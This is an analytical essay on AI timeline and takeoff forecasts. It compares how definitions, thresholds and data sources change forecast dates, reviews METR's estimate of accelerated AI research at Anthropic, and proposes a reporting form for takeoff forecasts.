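| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Forecast |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050 | Forecast, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2047 | Forecast, if AGI comes before 2100 |
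| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | Forecast |
| AI Futures Project, quoted by thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Forecast, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| AI Futures Project, quoted by thezvi | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Forecast, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | Months-long AI research projects automated | mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation |
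| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Goal |

Many of these dates fall in 2027 or 2028, but they refer to different events. An automated coder only has to replace programmers, while an AI that outdoes the best researchers must also choose what to work on. The November forecast puts this harder milestone in 2027, so Kokotajlo's April estimate for the automated coder is already out of date.

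OpenAI's date is a goal rather than a forecast. A company can set a goal that it has a 30% chance of reaching, or a 90% chance, and readers can't tell which from the date alone. The company can also move people and computing power towards the goal, and it may judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

Metaculus comes closest to AI Impacts' experiment. About 1,800 people forecast the weak version and about 1,900 the strong one. Many probably forecast both, so most of the four-year gap between the two dates should come from the definitions. One oddity of the definitions is that an AI could transform the economy before anyone checked whether it could build the model car.

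The choice of milestone can also change which forecaster has the shorter timelines. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update expects the automated coder sooner than Eli Lifland does, but expects AI that matches top experts later than he does.

### The same question to different people

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and staff of the AI company Anthropic the same questions. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. The wording was identical, so most of this gap must be a difference in belief, even if the two groups picture somewhat different discoveries.

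The same question can mean different things to different respondents. Over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. Many of Anthropic's staff write software, while the American workers include nurses and drivers, so the two groups could answer very differently even if they agreed completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

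Experts also disagree. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the most confident quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and the least confident quarter gave it at most 30%. A published proof leaves little room for argument about definitions, so these experts must have disagreed about what AI will be able to do.

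The same seems true of the widest gap in the table, between the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median is 2050, and the AI Futures Project, which gives AI that matches top experts a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their definitions are fairly similar. The AI Futures Project requires the skill of top experts rather than 90th-percentile professionals, while the panel's definition allows no exceptions among mainly non-physical occupations. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap of twenty years. The surveys are half a year apart, and some of the panel may have changed their minds since, but much of the disagreement is probably about how fast AI will improve.

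A small survey by the news outlet Cybernews is harder to interpret. In October 2026 it asked 103 researchers when they expected AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. That puts the median answer around 2030, about twenty years before that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Doing "a wide range" of tasks is a much easier test than doing every non-physical occupation, but the two surveys also asked different people. Without putting both definitions to one group, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the choice of respondents. The exact figures should also be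 treated with caution, because about 6% of the Cybernews sample said that superintelligence already exists.

### Conditional dates

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance of that was 80%. If half of this 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The unconditional median is therefore later than 2050. It is the year in which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.5/0.8 is 0.625. If the conditional chance rises steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2070, it reaches 62.5% in 2060, and a newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would give a date ten years too early. If the chance of AGI before 2100 were below 50%, there would be no unconditional median this century, however early the conditional median was.

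Even the 40% is approximate, because multiplying two panel medians doesn't always give the median of the experts' own products. For example, three hypothetical experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 99%, 80% and 50%. Assuming it arrives by then, they might put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 30%, 90% and 50% respectively. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives about 30%, 72% and 25%, and the median of those is 30%. The two methods would agree if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions. To get the true figure, the institute would have to multiply each expert's answers and then take the median.

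The 80% is the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so the remaining 20% includes futures in which AGI exists but the panel is divided about it. Answers to such questions are easy to misread. In an earlier report by the institute, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average prediction was 23%. The report presented this as a plain probability until critics objected, according to a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is sure that exactly 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and otherwise none, even though only the second expert thinks a majority could choose it.

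AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no government slowdown, a condition that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges was previously unclear. Some of its authors had already been making that assumption, while their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for a slowdown. Anyone who thinks governments may well pause AI development should expect later dates than these forecasts give, even if they agree about the technology.

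### When a forecaster's own date moves

A forecaster's date can appear to move because readers compare different statistics. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI automating all coding in 2027. By the turn of the year, its authors' forecast had moved to the early 2030s, and news reports described a postponement of several years. But 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and smaller chances after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

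According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a clarification by the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* were among the outlets that compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, had been 2030 all along. Some of the change was real, though, because the project's new model gave dates three to five years later than its old one.

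Forecast dates also shift when forecasters change the threshold they use as a proxy for a milestone. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of an automated coder by choosing the time horizon it would require and extending METR's trend to that point. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo kept the same milestone but lowered the required time horizon, and his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

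If the time horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold cut in the required horizon brings the forecast date forward by about 13 months. Only a cut of about 23-fold would account for the whole shift of a year and a half. If the cut was smaller, new evidence or other parts of the model must explain the rest. There is also no agreed value for the required horizon. The AI Futures Project has since conceded that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

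Partly for this reason, it now gives the most weight to coding uplift. In August 2026 Kokotajlo thought that AI was already making programmers twice as fast, an uplift of 2. To reach his threshold of 20, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his pace of five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until about May 2028.

Estimates of the current uplift differ. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. METR's lowest measured figure is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. That figure would delay the date until spring 2030. Disagreement about the current uplift can therefore move this forecast by two and a half years, far more than the choice of uplift threshold does.

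Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave about the same date for the automated coder. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

By November 2026 Lifland had moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. He had not changed his definition, so the earlier date reflected a change in his beliefs. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected to using the same evidence to bring forward the date for AI that matches top experts in every field. He argued that METR had studied AI research, whereas people who expect a long wait usually think the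 obstacles lie outside it, for example in collecting data from other fields. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that getting from the first milestone to the second is a matter of more AI research, so faster research brings both dates forward. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept all of METR's findings without changing the later date.

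## By which criteria has an AI takeoff already begun?

On 10 June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "the takeoff has started". In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson announced a take-off in American productivity, and in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. They used different indicators, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

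In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) relied mostly on what AI could do. He wrote that existing systems were smarter than people in many ways, that some scientists reported being two or three times more productive, and that AI was helping to build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He gave no threshold for any of these. He also described progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Such a curve has no beginning, so on this description June 2025 is no better a starting date than June 2020.

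The scientists' reports are weak evidence. A month after Altman's essay, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers now, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

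Altman's date is also early by the standards of people who expect dramatic change. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the idea of a technological singularity, predicted human-level AI for around 2029 (Fortune, 2026). Bostrom defines a takeoff as beginning at human-level AI, so Kurzweil's forecast would put the start about four years after Altman's date.

Brynjolfsson's indicator was productivity, while Amodei's was AI's contribution to AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Amodei named this contribution as his first concern when he called on the industry to slow down. Amodei had already written in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

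### Faster progress on tests

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. If a takeoff begins with a lasting rise in the pace of progress, the AI takeoff began in April 2024, 14 months before Altman's essay.

To check for an acceleration, Epoch AI fitted several curves to the data, including a single straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Two separate straight lines predicted best on three of the four indicators, including METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. This is fairly good evidence of an acceleration, but not of a runaway one, because two straight lines describe a single step up to a faster but steady pace. If each improvement made the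 next come sooner, progress should look more like a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Epoch AI uses METR's time horizons, it places the break in October 2024 rather than April, and the pace rises by 40% rather than 90%. Epoch AI also cautions that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single break, whereas real accelerations may be more continuous.

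Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the April break in the index. Either the April date is some months too early, or something else started the acceleration.

The size of the acceleration depends on the scale of the index, because a statistical model determines how much ability one point represents. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 115 in one year and from 115 to 145 in the next, so progress seems to double. If its designers had made each point above 115 represent twice as much ability, the same AI systems would have gone from 115 to 130, and progress would seem steady. The case for an acceleration would be stronger if the acceleration also appeared in natural units, such as hours.

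The growth rate of METR's time horizons depends heavily on the starting year. Globaia, an educational website, gives the longest horizon as about two seconds in 2019 and about 17 hours in April 2026. That is 15 doublings in a little over seven years, or one about every six months. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Measured from that model to April 2026, the horizon doubled roughly every three months.

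Both calculations end with the figure of 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable because its tests contain few tasks that long. AI's progress therefore becomes harder to measure reliably by time horizons just as the horizons become long enough to matter for automating research.

The dates also depend on the required success rate. These horizons are for tasks that the AI completes half the time. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Its 50% horizon was 10.7 times as long, so if horizons double every four months, AI reaches any given horizon about 14 months later when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%.

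In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos scored above the trend on programming tasks. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single result could be a fluke. Anthropic had also been lagging on Epoch AI's index, so it might only have caught up. Or it might have increased the computing power used for training by an unusually large amount, which would bring future progress forward without raising the pace for long. Results from later models would be needed to tell whether these explanations were enough.

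### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026, the company reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the growth was logistic, the share took at most about four months to rise from 1% to 10%. The choice of threshold therefore makes little difference to the date here, whereas it moved electricity's arrival by about a decade.

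The definition of "leading" a piece of research makes much more difference. Anthropic chooses that definition and used its own models to make the ratings, so the measurement depends partly on an AI's opinion of AI's contribution. The share of tasks that AI leads also may not reflect how important those tasks are. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that in METR's view AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

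Anthropic's measurements of itself also warrant some caution. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The index may be better than the survey, but outsiders need to be able to check some of its ratings before relying on it.

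Amodei's indicator, the share of code that AI writes, is easier to count but less informative about research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer from Anthropic's output of code how much faster its researchers had become, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. One difficulty raised in the discussion of his estimate is that faster coding lets people test more ideas without making good ideas more common. Another is that research includes work other than coding. If coding takes half of researchers' time and the other work in each experiment takes as long as before, even instant code can only double the number of experiments. The share of code can therefore mislead, much as horsepower figures did for early electric factories.

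### Two years of progress in one

The pace of a company's progress is a better indicator of takeoff than the share of work its AI does, because the pace reflects the effect of that work. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

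METR estimates that the test scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi quotes this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with METR's broader judgement, which also draws on unpublished evidence. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

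People disagree about this result partly because they count different models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's document for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7, and the newer models explain most of the difference. thezvi concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace changed only once, in a jump with Mythos.

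The estimate also depends on which developers are included. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. For a claim about AI as a whole, 1.4 seems the better figure, and it corresponds to about 17 months of progress in a year rather than 24.

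Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, so the objection about scales applies here too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons METR gives why it might be overestimating the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline exaggerates a later acceleration, just as wartime price gaps exaggerate the convergence of prices after 1815. METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, for instance if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

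METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old pace, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.6. Even on METR's central estimates, this would not meet a criterion that required AI to double progress on its own.

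Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a sceptic would need to see the evidence behind the 80%. METR's judgement still deserves more weight than a company's own, because METR took no payment for the work and had access to far more data than earlier outside reviewers.

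### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy contains an onset criterion that can be met in two ways, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Either a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace.

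The baseline takes in both the pace that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has actually made without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration. This is a more careful criterion than most, since it specifies an indicator, a threshold, a baseline and a cause. Even so, Anthropic's answer changed within a few months:

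| Date in 2026 | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public version of Anthropic's risk report | Progress has sped up, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | Central estimate just below 2, but "plausible" that it exceeds 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| 2 November | First amendment to the share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
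| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the share prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the prospectus assesses the company's overall progress, including models that do not exist yet. But the dates depend on more than the evidence. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either the data or the baseline, so nobody could reliably tell in August whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

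METR assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published together with its larger study. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers at METR and Anthropic who worked on the question lean towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the threshold had clearly enough been crossed by November.

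The word "expect" in the policy removes most of the delay in detecting faster progress. Test scores show faster progress only after researchers have made it, and by the time the scores are conclusive, research may have been faster for a year. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. The delay matters because Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft, and monitoring of all its important AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

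Outsiders can no longer check the date, because Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its determination of 10 November is therefore best read as a forecast by a well-informed party rather than as a measurement. On observed data, Anthropic is more likely than not close to the threshold, but the data do not establish that it has crossed it, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the baseline is disputed.

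### Does the speed-up sustain itself?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. Capabilities improve through growth in computing power and through better algorithms. Let c and a be their contributions to the old pace. If c stays the same and AI multiplies a by k, overall progress doubles when

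c + ka = 2(c + a)

so k = 2 + c/a. If computing power contributes between half as much as algorithms and the same amount, k is between 2.5 and 3. Algorithms must therefore improve up to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same growth in computing power, tripling that speed takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a labour uplift of about ten. This is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, which would help more than hiring ten times as many staff, because they would get in one another's way.

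In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate of ten, which she acknowledges is very uncertain. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and described their own speed rather than the company's. Cotra also derived her estimate by assuming that AI had roughly doubled overall progress, so it is not independent evidence of that doubling.

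Sceptics had already doubted much smaller figures. When staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast. The dispute matters less than it sounds because overall progress depends on the square root of the uplift. If computing power and algorithms contribute equally, an uplift of L for researchers raises overall progress by a factor of (1 + √L)/2, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An uplift of 4 gives 1.5 and one of 12 gives 2.2, so a threefold disagreement about the uplift changes the estimate of overall progress by about half, though this is still enough to decide whether progress has doubled.

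A doubled pace need not keep increasing. Under the condition derived earlier for a software intelligence explosion, successive improvements come faster without extra computing power only if r, the return to research effort, is greater than 1. One faster trend since October 2025 is compatible with r above or below 1, especially as computing power has kept growing. Successive estimates of the speed-up, 1.5 and 1.7 from Anthropic and 1.9 from METR, do not establish that it is growing, because the first was only a lower bound and the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came mainly from adding newer models to the data.

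Cotra offers a better argument for feedback. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, while good ideas are running out faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep growing to hold progress at the new pace. If Anthropic sustains a doubled pace for several years without much faster growth in staff or computing power, AI must be strengthening the research that improves it, but one year is too short to tell.

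METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more evidence. It also learned that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone. Recursive self-improvement has not begun if it requires an AI to design its successor without human help, as The Indian Express defines it.

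### Productivity and output

Brynjolfsson's claim is easier to compare with earlier take-offs. He estimates that American productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He thinks the United States is moving from the investment phase of the productivity J-curve to a "harvest phase", in which earlier spending on AI starts to raise measured output.

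One year of data cannot establish this. If productivity growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, as in the earlier example, an increase of 1.3 points is less than one standard error after one year and must last more than five years to reach two standard errors. Brynjolfsson himself says that several more periods of sustained growth are needed to confirm a trend.

His estimate also depended on which release of the data he used. Official statisticians had just cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output is unchanged, fewer workers mean higher productivity. But the 403,000 jobs removed are only about a quarter of one percent of American employment, so the revision explains perhaps a fifth of the increase from 1.4% to 2.7%. The rest depends on output, and part of the evidence for output was a provisional estimate that the economy grew at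 an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025.

Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, looked at the same economy and saw AI "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He found no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He said a J-curve might or might not explain the delay. That explanation is hard to test, because weak productivity growth can count as the investment phase and strong growth as the harvest phase. To make it testable, an economist would have to specify in advance how long the investment phase can last.

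The evidence is stronger within the technology industry. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He thinks the industry's earlier job cuts corrected for overhiring during the pandemic, but that continued cuts during a boom suggest a large contribution from AI. The gains of the 1990s also appeared first in the industries that made the new technology. Brynjolfsson reports that many businesses still use AI minimally, although a small group of heavy users finish weeks of work in hours.

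A lasting rise in the growth of output per worker to 2.7% a year would still be an ordinary acceleration by historical standards, only slightly larger than that of the late 1990s. Output per worker would double in about 26 years instead of 50. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires total output to double in four years.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed broader tests in his 2021 journal article *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. If computers were about to push growth up without limit, national statistics should show, among other signs, productivity growth accelerating and capital's share of national income rising, because a growing share of income would go to the owners of machines that can replace workers. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Brynjolfsson's figure is relevant to the first test, but one good year is not enough to pass it. The second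 test is useful because a productivity boom in which wages kept pace would look more like the 1990s than like the start of an AI takeoff.

### The criteria compared

The table uses evidence available by early December 2026. Where a criterion has no agreed threshold, the table gives one used for an earlier transition or by an AI forecaster.

| Criterion | Threshold | Met? | Date if met | Who measures it |
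|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on AI tests | Lasting rise in the trend | Yes, though its size depends on the scale | April or October 2024 | Epoch AI, partly from METR's data |
| Share of code written by AI | Most of the code at major AI companies | Yes, according to Amodei | By June 2026 | The companies |
| Share of research led by AI | 10% at Anthropic | Yes, by Anthropic's own ratings | Between February and August 2026 | Anthropic |
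| Speed of progress at Anthropic | Twice the baseline, in substantial part because of AI | Disputed on observed data; met by expectation, according to Anthropic | 10 November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed its decision | Anthropic and METR |
| Speed of progress across AI developers | Twice the earlier pace | No; about 1.4 times | – | METR |
| Self-sustaining feedback | Progress keeps accelerating without extra computing power | Not shown | – | No agreed measure |
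| Recursive self-improvement | AI designs its successor without human help | No | – | AI companies and METR |
| American productivity | Lasting rise in growth | Not confirmed | 2025, if the rise lasts | Government statisticians |
| World output | 10% growth in a year | No | – | National statistical offices |

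## How should a forecast of AI takeoff state and compare its criteria?

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Unlike most forecasters, he grades his predictions every autumn, and when a prediction has several conditions, he grades it against all of them, not just the easiest. By his own grading, two of his previous ten predictions came true, five partly did and three failed. But Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that "AGI 2027" has no definition. Benaich will therefore have to define the term when he grades the prediction in autumn 2027.

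Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and at 2028 or 2029 that October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Part of his reason is the progress of AI agents, so he has probably changed his mind about the technology. But without a fixed criterion, nobody can rule out that he has also lowered his standard for AGI. He also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a different aim from accuracy.

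### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question fails the test if a clairvoyant who could see the whole future still could not say whether the event had happened. "AGI 2027" fails, and so does one of the guidelines' own examples, whether an AI will show a goal that its makers did not supply.

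Ordinary words can also leave the date of an event unclear. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company, will "expand to London". That could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying the first paying passenger, and these events would come months apart.

Some careful definitions also fail because they depend on something nobody can observe. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the superhuman AI researcher, described as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could have the best human researchers in the world. No company is likely to face that choice, so even someone who saw every event of 2027 would have to guess what the company would have preferred. Scoring the forecast requires an observable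 substitute, such as the company's pace of progress compared with a stated baseline.

A question can pass the test without being useful. One market on Manifold, a prediction site, lets people bet on whether six months or fewer will pass between AGI and superintelligence. Monthly polls that leave both terms undefined determine the dates, and each milestone is counted as reached in the first month when more respondents answer yes than no. A clairvoyant could easily report the poll results, but the market measures the time between two changes of opinion, which could be much longer or shorter than the time between the arrivals of the two kinds of AI.

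### A reporting form

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem with outbreak forecasts and agreed on a checklist. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, describe how 46 specialists rated possible items for importance and settled on 19. The checklist covers what scientists should report, not how they should forecast. Other researchers can use it to grade published work. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* turned the checklist into nine criteria and gave studies that map the risk from mosquito-borne viruses up to two points per criterion.

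Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria, the rules that determine its answer, to a legal contract. If two forecasters read the rules carefully and still understand them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

A form for takeoff forecasts can borrow from both practices. The items marked "new" are proposals based on the disputes over earlier take-offs. Neither practice requires them as separate entries, although a good question writer might include them.

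| Item | What to state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity whose movement counts | Platforms, epidemiology |
| Population | One laboratory, one country, all developers or the world | New |
| Onset threshold | The level or growth rate that starts the takeoff | Platforms |
| Maturity threshold | The level that completes it | New |
| Persistence rule | How long the change must last, and which day then counts as the start | New |
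| Capability or use | What AI could do, or what people do with it | New |
| Data | The source, a substitute for it, and the version that counts | Platforms, epidemiology; the version is new |
| Judge | Who decides, and by when | Platforms |
| Conditions | What the forecast assumes, and how likely that is | Platforms, epidemiology; the probability is new |
| Distribution | The chance of onset by several dates, and of no onset at all | Platforms, epidemiology |
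| Other thresholds | The date under two or three alternatives | New |
| Version | The date of issue and any later changes | Platforms, epidemiology |

Naming the indicator prevents two people from using one word for different events. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, so readers learn little from a term alone. Even summarizing a definition can change it. Lee describes the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In other summaries, it must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost isn't mentioned. Both versions may be shortened from the same text, but taken literally they describe events that could be years apart. A forecast should therefore include its full definition.

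A forecast should state which developers its criterion covers, so that readers don't mistake the leader's progress for everybody's. METR estimates the recent speed-up at 1.9 times at Anthropic, which is close to a threshold of 2, and 1.4 times across all developers, which is well short of it.

If a forecast has no maturity threshold, a reader may compare one person's date for the start of takeoff with another person's date for its end. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* avoids this by specifying a start (the first AGI), an end (a superintelligence that has caused major social, political or environmental change) and a maximum of six months between them.

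A persistence rule prevents a short burst of progress from counting as a takeoff, but it also means that a takeoff is confirmed some time after it begins. Metaculus resolves date questions to the day on which events satisfied the criteria, even if the proof comes later. A takeoff forecast should specify whether its date is when the takeoff begins or when it is confirmed.

The entry on capability or use helps forecasters avoid a mistake that Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes to much of the field. Forecasters extend the trend in AI's time horizons on tests, then assume that AI can do real work of the same length. Using OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, he finds that the length of real tasks AI could do with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implied. His comparison covers only four months and uses little data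 from Anthropic, which has published less detail and where METR found faster progress. He still has a good case for stating capability and use separately, because the gap between them can change.

A data source named in a forecast can disappear before the forecast comes due. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which concerned a contest for programs that imitate human conversation, resolved as "Ambiguous". The platform's better-known question on weakly general AI requires only a test of the type that would win that medal, so it can still be resolved without the contest. When a source disappears, Metaculus tries to find an equivalent unless the question says otherwise. Published figures can also be revised. The first figures for American productivity in the late 1990s did not show an acceleration that appeared in later ones, so a forecast should say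 whether the first published figure or the revised one counts.

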